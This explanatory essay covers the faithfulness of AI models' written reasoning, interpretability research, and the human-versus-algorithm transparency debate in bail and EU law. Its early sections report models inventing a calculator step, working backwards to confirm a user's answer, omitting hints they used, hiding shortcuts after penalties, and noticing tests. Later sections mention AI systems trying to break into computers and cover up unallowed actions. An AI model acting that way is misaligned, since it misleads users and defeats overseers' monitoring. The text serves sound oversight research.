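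The steps a language model writes down are sometimes the ones it used. Lindsey and colleagues compared two problems that Claude 3.5 Haiku solved in writing. For the square root of 0.64, it wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and their diagram of its computation showed that it had used this step. The other problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not work out directly. In one version, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of any calculation, though they say their method might have missed one.

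In another version, the user added that he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step in the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The diagram shows that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. The true cosine is about 0.755, which would have given 3.8. Someone reading only the written steps would not have seen that Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer.

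The researchers could also detect this without looking inside the model. They changed the number that the user suggested, and Claude changed its reasoning to arrive at the new number. When they did the same with the square root, Claude sometimes wavered but always ended with 8. Researchers can run a test like this on thousands of questions.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave multiple-choice questions to two models that write out their reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each question appeared once on its own and once with a hint to one of the answers. In one of the six kinds of hint, the user mentioned that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. In another, the answer appeared in code that seemed to be for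 grading the test. If a model chose C without the hint and A with it, the hint had probably made the difference, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it.

A model may also change its answer by chance, so the researchers had to correct for that. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and the hint always points to an option the model did not choose without it. With the hint, the model switches to the hinted option 40 times and to one of the two remaining options 6 times. Chance therefore accounts for about 3 switches per option, and the hint for about 37 of the 40. If 10 of the 37 written explanations mention the hint, the model has named its actual reason 27 per cent of the time.

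Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used them, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Both did so less often when there was more reason to hide the hint, such as when it was an answer that someone had obtained without permission. Unfaithful explanations were longer on average than faithful ones, so a reader could not take length as a sign that an explanation was faithful.

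In another experiment, Chen, Benton and colleagues rewarded models during training for following hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six training settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Training often contains such loopholes by accident, and the result worries developers because they had hoped to find them by reading what the models write.

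### When a model needs to write

The hints are a severe test of written reasoning because a model can follow one without any reasoning. It can adopt the professor's answer and write an explanation that doesn't mention the hint. But if a model cannot write a long program or solve a difficult engineering problem without writing down intermediate results, an observer can read those results. A model planning something complicated and forbidden would then have trouble keeping the whole plan out of its written reasoning. On this argument, even with a mention rate of 25 per cent for hints, written reasoning could be quite informative about the hardest tasks, where misbehaviour could also do the most damage.

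But the argument holds only as long as models need to write out their reasoning. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have noticed this change in their own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

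These findings do not come from repeating the hint experiment, so they don't show whether newer models would mention a hint more or less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. A model might become more candid about the reasons it writes down but write down fewer of them, and the two changes would partly cancel out for a company trying to catch misbehaviour.

### Penalising the wrong thing

Developers might respond by training models to write better reasons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes how this can go wrong. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

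A model can avoid this kind of penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by continuing to take them without writing about them. Training adjusts the weights towards whatever lowers the penalty, whether or not that is the change the engineers intended. Counting only the open mentions would have made the training look much more effective than it was. Google needed evidence from outside the model's reasoning to find the other shortcuts. The company cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

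People also learn which reasons they may give. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the United States Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not exclude people from a jury because of their race. If a defendant raises a plausible complaint, the prosecutor has to give a reason unrelated to race. In 2007 the psychologists Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton had students and practising lawyers play the prosecutor and choose which of two possible jurors to exclude. Some participants saw a black man and others saw a white man with the same background. They excluded him more often when he was black, but hardly any of them mentioned race. Instead they gave reasons that sounded good, pointing to something in his background that might make him sympathetic to the defence.

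The participants may well have believed the reasons they gave. Someone who is slightly more suspicious of a black juror may find his background slightly more worrying, just as a sunny day can make a baker's sales forecast look more convincing to a loan officer. A rule against naming a reason does not distinguish people who hide it from people who never noticed it. Sommers and Norton could detect the influence of race only because they changed the juror's race and nothing else. Chen, Benton and colleagues detected the influence of a hint in the same way. A judge who hears a prosecutor explain an exclusion cannot make this comparison, because there is no second version of the case in which only the juror's race is different.

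The comparison with people is limited because a lawyer who has learned not to mention race in court can usually still mention it to a friend, whereas training changes the weights that produce everything a model writes. There is therefore no setting in which the model is certain to write as it did before. On the other hand, Google could have kept a copy of its model from before the penalty and compared the two, which nobody can do with a lawyer.

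### Reading the mechanism in late 2026

If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten and penalties can teach them to hide the rest, developers have a strong motive to study the mechanism directly. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to do this, has gone through several rounds of hope and disappointment. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers first looked for units that each stood for one concept, such as cats, and did not find them. In 2023 they began to find concepts in combinations of units, the approach behind the addition diagram. By 2025 much of the excitement had gone. Teams that mapped the same model got different results, features that had looked precise proved vague, and most attempts to use the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection did no better than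 simpler methods.

In the autumn of 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on single units too early. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the units he examined in the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3 have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7 per cent have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the units in an older model. He cites a unit that reacts to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines, which earlier tools might have listed as unrelated topics. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe units briefly and predict when they will be active.

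If this is right, researchers may no longer need a replacement network, which would remove one source of error in diagrams like the one for 36 + 59. Some people at OpenAI saw the essay as a historic breakthrough, while several specialists thought it was merely fine. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls it solid but in some ways overstated, and notes that the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent measure different things. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis and says the exact percentage depends on what counts as a single job.

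Even a complete list of what each unit does would not explain a decision. Someone could know that one unit reacts to a 9 at the end of a number and another to sums near 92 without knowing how they combine to produce 95. Adding 36 and 59 involved two paths and a handful of groups of features. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their most consistent finding was the complexity behind even simple answers.

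Another approach translates the network's internal activity into ordinary language instead of a diagram. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One receives the numbers from a point inside the network and describes them in words. The other receives only the words and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies more when the reconstruction is closer. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can only guess at it.

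The result is far easier to read than a diagram of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that experts had to interpret the output of earlier tools. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the company used the new tool to look for problems and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it had detected a test, although its output did not mention this. Such cases are useful to find because a model might behave better when it detects a test.

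But Durán and Jongsma's objection to opaque explainers applies to this tool, which is itself a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The second copy may be able to use a partly false description, for instance if the false part usually accompanies something true. A translator trained on thousands of explanations of arithmetic might add a carried 1 to its account of a sum, for the same reason Claude did. The team therefore checked their examples against other methods, and found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

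Researchers at the largest companies no longer aim first for a full explanation of how a model works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could test in practice. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to break networks down completely into understandable parts, but now gives priority to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

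One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less valuable. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents, including attempts by AI systems to break into other people's computers and to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what led a system to act, and they would not want to depend on its own account if it has tried to hide something. Lindsey's team is finding it workable to translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models in service. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

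## Bail in New York and the argument over a double standard

Researchers have traced part of how a language model adds 36 and 59, but nobody can do the same for a judge deciding whether a defendant goes home or to jail. Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to demand more openness from a machine doing the judge's job than from the judge. Bail is a good test of their argument because judges make very many bail decisions, courts record what happens afterwards, and economists have compared the judges' results with those of an algorithm.

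In New York City, a person whom the police arrest and hold comes before a judge within 24 hours. *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), by ideas42, a non-profit that applies behavioural research, describes the judge's task as estimating how likely the defendant is to return for later court dates. The judge can release him on his word or with conditions, or set bail, and a defendant who cannot pay bail waits in jail. Most American states also let judges consider whether a defendant is dangerous, but New York's law did not.

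### Predicting who will come back

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which New York judges had decided whether to release the defendant before trial. The judges released about 74 per cent of the defendants, and about 15 per cent of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm to estimate each defendant's chance of missing court from facts such as the charge, criminal record, earlier missed court dates and age. They left out race and ethnicity, according to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's policy digest of the paper.

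The algorithm is a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before and whether they are under 25, and gives each group a number. The training program adds the trees one at a time, each built to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A defendant's score is the sum of their numbers from all the trees. A person can read a single tree but can't keep hundreds in mind at once, so the algorithm is opaque in much the same way as a neural network.

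The judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of the people released from this group missed court.

### Learning from lenient judges

That figure does not show that the algorithm would have made better decisions overall, because outcomes are known only for defendants whom judges released. If the algorithm rates a jailed man as safe, nobody can check whether he would have returned to court, just as the bank could not check whether the baker it refused would have repaid. The man's record may match those of hundreds of released defendants, but the judge also saw him in court, and may have noticed that he was drunk or that none of his family had come.

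Differences between judges help to fill the gap. Within one courthouse and season, the court calendar largely determines which judge a defendant meets, so the judges there see similar groups of people. Some judges release many more defendants than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants.

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
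| Strict judge | 800 | 136 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 100 whom the algorithm rates riskiest | 800 | 124 |

The strict judge jails 100 more people than the lenient one, and 44 fewer people miss court. To find out whether the algorithm would have chosen the extra 100 people better, the researchers start with the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and remove the 100 the algorithm rates riskiest. In this example, 56 of those 100 had missed court, so the algorithm does better than the strict judge with the same number of people in jail. It could match the strict judge by jailing fewer than 80 extra people. The method doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done, but it assumes that the lenient judge had no special skill in choosing the first 100 people to jail, because the algorithm keeps those people in jail too.

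In the real data, the stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. Using the algorithm to choose whom to jail could have produced the same fall in missed court dates with roughly half as many additional people jailed.

To estimate the effect on the whole city, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes for jailed defendants. They assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, and checked how much the results depended on this assumption. If the algorithm had released as many people as the judges did, up to 24.7 per cent fewer would have failed to appear. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no rise in failures to appear. For every 100,000 defendants, that would mean either about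 2,800 fewer people missing court or about 11,000 fewer in jail. The paper's summary calls these gains reductions in crime, but in the digest the 24.7 per cent clearly refers to missed court dates.

The judges were also inconsistent. The researchers trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions rather than defendants' behavior. Its predictions reflected how judges usually decided similar cases, and following them led to better outcomes than the judges' own decisions. So whatever made individual judges depart from their usual pattern, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, seems to have misled them more often than it informed them.

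### Objections to the estimates

A judge may care about things that missed court dates do not measure. She might fear for a man's wife and jail him even though he would certainly return to court, whatever the law tells her to consider. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes and found that the algorithm could have reduced every category of crime, including violent crime. They also changed the release rule so that Black or Hispanic people made up no larger a share of those jailed than of all defendants. According to the digest, this lowered the gain only from 24.7 to 23.0 per cent.

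Other critics object to the prediction task itself. Some people miss court because they run away, but others forget, have no childcare or cannot leave work. In 2020 Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah showed that New Yorkers with summonses for minor offences missed court less often when the city redesigned the form and sent text reminders. An accurate prediction that someone will miss court could therefore lead a judge to jail a person who would have come if reminded.

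The judges may also have good private information that outsiders cannot see. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) write that behavioural research gives strong reasons to expect errors, because everyone finds this kind of prediction difficult, including experienced judges. In separate work, Rambachan looked for errors that neither a judge's private information nor her preferences could plausibly explain. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that he found systematic errors in at least 20 per cent of New York judges. Other judges may make such errors too, but the evidence shows them for only a minority. Rambachan stresses that replacing judges with algorithms would not necessarily be better, because that depends on what the justice system is trying to achieve.

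In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate how risky white and Black defendants in New York were. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to judges treating equally risky people differently. The same economists later applied their method to a machine-learning algorithm for New York and found that it also discriminated against Black defendants, although race was not among its inputs.

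Some doubt that algorithms predict better than people, and the evidence is mixed. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that volunteers with no legal training predicted reoffending as accurately as the COMPAS program. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told immediately whether each answer was right, and algorithms also did better when both had more information. A bail judge gets far poorer feedback than the volunteers did. She may learn weeks later that someone she released has disappeared, and she never learns whether someone she jailed would have come back.

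### What judges do with a score

All the gains in the New York study come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides, but courts that use scores normally leave the decision to the judge. New York introduced a new release score in late 2019, after five years and 2.7 million dollars of work. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, from the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, describes the hearing of a 41-year-old contractor whose new case involved the same woman as an earlier felony conviction. His lawyer said that his score, 25 out of 25, was scientific evidence that people in similar situations would make all their court dates. "He does have a perfect score," the judge replied, and released him without bail.

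How a prediction is presented to judges can matter as well as its accuracy. Before June 2011, bail judges in Kentucky saw each defendant's predicted risk without any advice. From that month, they also received recommendations in some cases. The economist Albright used the change to show that recommendations affected the judges' decisions independently of the prediction. Albright argues that this is because a recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released defendant does something terrible. A judge who follows a score for that reason may not find it convincing.

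Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges improve on a score when they override it. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to use such a score. For each judge, they estimated how much misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) would have occurred if the same share of defendants had been released based on the score alone. They again used differences in leniency between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved.

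Suppose the economists take all defendants with a risk score below some cut-off. A judge who releases 70 per cent of them sees misconduct in 14 per cent of those released, a judge who releases 80 per cent sees 16 per cent, and one who releases 90 per cent sees 18 per cent. Extending the line to an imaginary judge who releases everybody gives an estimate of 20 per cent for the whole group, including the people whom real judges jailed. They repeated this for many cut-offs so that they could match the score to each judge's actual release rate.

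On average, misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher under the judges' decisions than they would have been under the score. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than random overrides would have. But the other 10 per cent beat the score on both accuracy and fairness. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

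Good and bad judges overrode the score about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference between them seems to come from how they used information outside the score. The weaker judges were also influenced by irrelevant events, jailing more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. This did not detectably improve their results. Requiring all judges to follow the score would therefore prevent many errors, but it would also stop the few judges who know something useful from acting on it.

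### The case for a single standard

If judges predict this badly and cannot see why, it may seem odd to reject an algorithm for being opaque. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords declared that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, answer that no judge has ever met such a standard. Their argument is roughly this:

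1. We accept a judge's practical reasons, meaning the beliefs and aims that she offers in support of a decision, although they do not reveal the process that produced it.
2. An opaque algorithm can supply reasons of the same practical kind.
3. How much a decision maker must explain depends on what is at stake, not on whether the decision maker is a person or a machine.
4. So an algorithm that decides about bail owes practical reasons, and we should not demand an account of its inner workings as well.

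Psychological evidence that people often misreport why they made a choice supports premise 1. Zerilli and colleagues add examples from the courts. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until one seems to justify it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's opinion of a witness's credibility. When a judge lists the factors she weighed, nobody can see how she arrived at the weights.

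We don't usually want the missing detail either. If someone asks why Mary stayed at home on Saturday, it is more helpful to say that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house than to list the states of her nerve cells. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explanation by beliefs and desires the intentional stance. He distinguishes it from the design stance, which explains how a thing's parts work together, and the physical stance, which relies on physics and chemistry. Zerilli and colleagues think the intentional stance is the right one for justifying decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

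For premise 2, they adopt four kinds of explanation that researchers had proposed for a car insurer's algorithm. In a bail case, the court could tell a defendant how much each fact about him counted, how people like him had behaved, or what happened in a similar earlier case. It could also give him a counterfactual explanation, for example that he would have been released if he had not missed court twice.

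Zerilli and colleagues consider several objections to premise 3. One algorithm can decide far more cases than one judge, but a supreme court's rulings also bind millions of people, and a larger effect raises the stakes for either. Nobody can dismiss or imprison an algorithm for a bad decision, but courts threaten people with penalties because they have motives that might lead them astray, and a bail algorithm has no such motives. Committee members must give reasons to one another, but people sometimes accept an empty reason. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she explained that she had to make copies.

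They allow one exception, which matters for bail. If an algorithm becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, it may be right to hold it to a higher standard of accuracy and fairness, since a city would otherwise have little reason to adopt it. They see no similar case for a higher standard of transparency, because as far as they know nobody has argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

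### A faulty sensor and a feature without a name

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh made that argument in a 2022 reply, using an aircraft as their example. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Its software could automatically adjust the aircraft's angle based on a single sensor. The sensor was faulty and indicated that the nose was too high, so the software pushed the nose down. Another 737 MAX crashed in a similar way in Ethiopia less than five months later.

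From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That is a good practical reason, but anyone trying to prevent another crash needs an explanation from the design stance, which is that the engineers had let one broken sensor control the aircraft. Günther and Kasirzadeh use this against premise 3. They accept that we sometimes want such an explanation for a person too, for example if a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities. We can seldom get one for people, but engineers can often get one for software and then change the design. Zerilli and colleagues hold that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. By that principle, we should require more transparency of machines because more is possible, and because their designers are responsible for what they do.

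Zerilli and colleagues can answer part of this. They want strict and repeated checks on any system that makes high-stakes decisions, whether machine or person, and crash investigation is a very thorough check. An investigator can need an explanation of the design even if not every passenger is entitled to one. The Boeing software was also conventional code, which its engineers could read. It was opaque mainly to the pilots, because the company had not told them about it. So the example is a strong argument for disclosure and testing, but a weaker one against neural networks.

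A bail algorithm can have the same sort of design fault. Suppose judges jail nearly everyone accused of armed robbery and release only a few, whose families have promised in court to bring them back. Nearly all of those few return. An algorithm trained on released defendants could then treat an armed robbery charge as a good sign, much as the pneumonia model treated asthma. The practical reason it gave, that the charge counted in the defendant's favour, would be true. To discover the mistake, somebody would have to ask about the algorithm's design, specifically how the researchers chose their data.

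Günther and Kasirzadeh's other objection is to premise 2. They imagine a network that recognises dogs in photographs by combining 1,200 numbers, one for each coloured dot. One decisive quantity inside it might be the seventh power of the first number, divided by the cube of the second, times the fourth, times the cube root of the fifth. This quantity corresponds to no ordinary belief, such as that dogs have four legs. If nobody can say what the network "believes", there are no practical reasons for anyone to report. A second program might provide an approximate reason, but nobody could check whether it was faithful.

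This may well be true of many networks that process images, but it has little force against the New York algorithm. Its inputs are things that courts already discuss, such as charges and missed court dates, and a clerk can change one of them and run the calculation again. The clerk can then say that the defendant would have been released with one fewer missed court date, without needing a second program or a theory that attributes beliefs to the algorithm. Nobody can run this test on a judge in an actual case, or on a prosecutor who has excluded a juror. So in bail decisions, an algorithm's behaviour can be more transparent than a judge's, contrary to what Zerilli and colleagues supposed. This makes premise 2 safer but weakens premise 3, since a court that can easily run such tests has no excuse for not running them.

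### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, also attacks premise 3. He is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that this settles what they owe. He thinks it matters what the hidden part of the process might do. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so he takes human opacity to be stable, similar from person to person, and safe. No hidden trait will lead a human decision maker to turn the universe into paper clips, as the AI does in the standard example of a system that pursues its goal with no regard for anything else. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. Hill finds them more worrying because they can also give plausible reasons after the fact, which could disguise what is going on.

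Hill adds that this is not prejudice against machines. If new kinds of people appeared who varied as much as AI systems do and might care as little about human concerns, we shouldn't let them decide for us either. The comparison with a driving test supports him, since an examiner can judge a learner after fifteen miles only because people are so alike.

The paper-clip worry hardly applies to bail, because a program that only outputs a risk score for each defendant has no way to pursue a strange plan. An AI agent running a court's whole calendar might. Judges also vary more than Hill's argument allows. In New York, some judges are much more likely than others to release otherwise comparable defendants, and in the mid-Atlantic city only one judge in ten could improve on the score. By contrast, a trained algorithm that nobody updates always gives the same answer to the same record.

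People know to look for familiar human failings in bail decisions, such as racial prejudice or a judge who is still thinking about last week's murder. Hill's more modest worry is that AI will invent new ways of being racist and of hiding it. The evidence from New York partly supports him, because an algorithm without access to race still discriminated. But economists detected this from outside, with the method they had used on judges. They could do so because they knew which groups to compare. The method could miss unfairness to a group that nobody has thought of, such as people who have recently moved between two particular boroughs. A city-wide algorithm would treat every member of that group unfairly, much as a software fault affects a whole fleet of driverless cars.

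Familiarity with the judges also revealed less about their errors than one might expect. New York lawyers have watched bail judges for generations, but it took extensive statistical analysis of large sets of records to show that judges released nearly half of the riskiest defendants.

### Reasons as commitments

In 2022 the philosopher Uwe Peters objected to premise 1. He accepts the experiments in which people confabulate, but thinks that critics draw the wrong conclusion from them. Someone who gives a reason also commits herself to it. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and hires someone with even less experience the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. Because she knows this, she has a motive to base later decisions on the reason she gave, even if it had nothing to do with the first one, and so her report becomes more accurate after she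 has made it.

The photograph experiments provide some support. Participants who had defended a swapped face tended to choose it over their original pick when they saw the same pair again. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues gave participants false feedback about their answers to political questions. Many accepted the false answers as their own, and the change in attitude was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

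An explanation program does not make the algorithm it describes conform to the explanation. Peters imagines a program that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a second program that explains those predictions by age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation will often fit the predictions, but it is wrong, and will stay wrong until an engineer corrects it. Peters also worries that people will trust such explanations too much, because they are used to hearing reasons from speakers who will try to live up to them, and may assume the same of a machine.

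He adds that opaque human judgement may have transparent origins. A doctor learns explicit rules, applies them until they become habits, and then forgets how she learned them. Her intuition is now opaque even to her, but it developed from reasons that other people had examined. A network learns from correlations in its data. Peters concedes that people also absorb prejudices in this way, and claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent. In the later paper *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) criticises the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen for overlooking the similarity between human and AI opacity, and argues that scientists do not need full transparency from AI to trust work that relies on it.

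Defenders of premise 1 can reply that a commitment concerns later cases, whereas the man in jail is asking about his own. The judge's consistency may help a later defendant, but the first man was still given a false reason. Consistency can also entrench a mistake. A judge might jail a low-risk man because his face reminds her of someone, but say it is because he lives in another state. If she then feels bound to treat all out-of-state defendants the same way, her stated reasons will match her real ones more closely, but her decisions will get worse. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges already gave an out-of-state address too much weight.

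Peters expects self-correction to work best where colleagues examine one another's decisions, as in courts. Bail hearings may not fit, because they are short and nobody can see whether jailing a defendant was a mistake. The inconsistency that Kleinberg and colleagues found suggests that any commitments New York's judges felt were weak. A points score needs no commitment. If it deducts the same number of points for every missed court date, a court that explains this to one defendant has also described exactly how the score will treat the next.

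The evidence on how well bail judges know their own reasons is mixed, though better than the experiments with stockings would suggest. Angelova and colleagues asked judges to rank the factors that mattered when they set money bail. The better and the weaker judges gave similar answers about facts that the score included, and court records showed that they had used those facts in similar ways. Among facts outside the score, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug or alcohol problems and financial resources. So the judges' answers contained information about how good their decisions were. But these group averages cannot establish why a judge jailed a particular man, and a judge would be unlikely to mention that she was still upset by a case from the week before.

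### What a single standard would require in bail

By this argument, a court that accepts a judge's short statement that a man has missed court twice cannot reject a bail algorithm only because nobody can follow its hundreds of decision trees. The algorithm can give the same kind of reason, and a clerk can test it. But the argument does not show that the algorithm is any good. Two opaque decision makers can differ greatly in reliability, and evidence such as the comparison with lenient judges is needed to assess it.

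The stronger conclusion, that nobody may ask more of the machine than practical reasons, is wrong. The city chooses the algorithm's data and target and can test it easily, and any fault in it would apply to every defendant. These differences between the algorithm and a judge justify different demands, though some of the demands could also apply to people. If high stakes require regular checks on results, as Zerilli and colleagues hold, then courts should also publish each judge's release rate and how often the people they released returned to court. Angelova and colleagues have shown how to compare such figures fairly.

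Philosophers disagree about whether a decision maker's inner workings matter to the defendant. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that a decision needs to be justifiable rather than transparent, even for someone who wants to challenge it, because he needs to know whether good reasons support it. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, hold that decision makers owe people proper consideration, and that using an opaque system can violate this duty. A judge who jails a man because of a number, without knowing whether it reflects his circumstances, has arguably not given him proper consideration, even if the number is accurate.

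To use the score well, the judge also needs to know which factors it includes. If a man moved in with his sister the week before his arrest, no database will show it, and the judge can reasonably consider the move alongside a score that leaves out housing. But if his earlier missed court dates have already lowered his score and the judge does not know this, she may count them against him a second time.

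## A refused phone contract and an unexplained jury verdict

A judge who uses a bail score needs to know which facts it includes, and so does a defendant who wants to dispute it. Two European courts have ruled on how much of an explanation people can demand when a decision goes against them. In the first case, a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check, and the court ruled that the credit agency had to explain its decision. In the second, a Belgian jury convicted a man of murder, and he received a 20-year sentence without learning why the jurors thought he was guilty. The court ruled that the jurors did not have to give their reasons.

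### What the credit agency owed its subject

The woman, called CK in the court papers, wanted a new phone contract or an extension of her old one. The phone company refused because an agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit by computer and found it too poor, as the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her how the assessment worked. The agency went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had sent her a score, which oddly suggested that her credit was very good, and had told her that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her.

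An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. The Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had sent CK nothing new. She sued again, and this time the court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert said this should include the facts the agency had used about her, its formula, the value it had assigned to each fact, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the agency's account.

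The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how much of this European law requires. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. Lawyers had disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, a dispute Müller also mentions. In February 2025 the judges held that it does. They reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their GDPR right to contest such decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

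The agency therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly, clearly and in a form that is easy to access. CK must be able to understand which facts about her the agency used and, as the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds, how it used them. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is short and clear. The complexity of the calculations does not excuse the agency. By this standard, the bank would not have explained its decision to the baker by printing every weight in its neural network.

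The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. The agency had given CK one result, and the phone company had apparently acted on another. The judges held that, if so, the agency has to explain the difference. In the terms used earlier, the law requires a faithful reason report.

The expert had wanted other people's scores because an explanation can be short and clear and still be false. The judges did not give CK a right to see those scores. If an agency believes that what a person asks for contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the judges ruled that a country may not decide the question in advance. CK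 may therefore never see the formula, but an agency can no longer withhold it from the authority or a court by calling it a secret. In March 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, alerted the trade body for financial service providers to the ruling.

### What would have had to be different

The judges suggested that the agency might explain a credit profile well enough by telling CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation.

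Suppose that Eva applies for a phone contract. She earns 1,800 euros a month, has lived at her present address for two years and has one unpaid bill. The company computes

S = 2m + 3y − 10b,

where m is her monthly income in hundreds of euros, y the number of years at her address and b the number of unpaid bills. It accepts anyone with at least 40 points. Eva has 36 + 6 − 10 = 32, so it refuses her. Each extra 100 euros of income is worth 2 points, and she is 8 points short. The company can therefore tell her, truthfully, that it would have accepted her if she had earned 2,200 euros.

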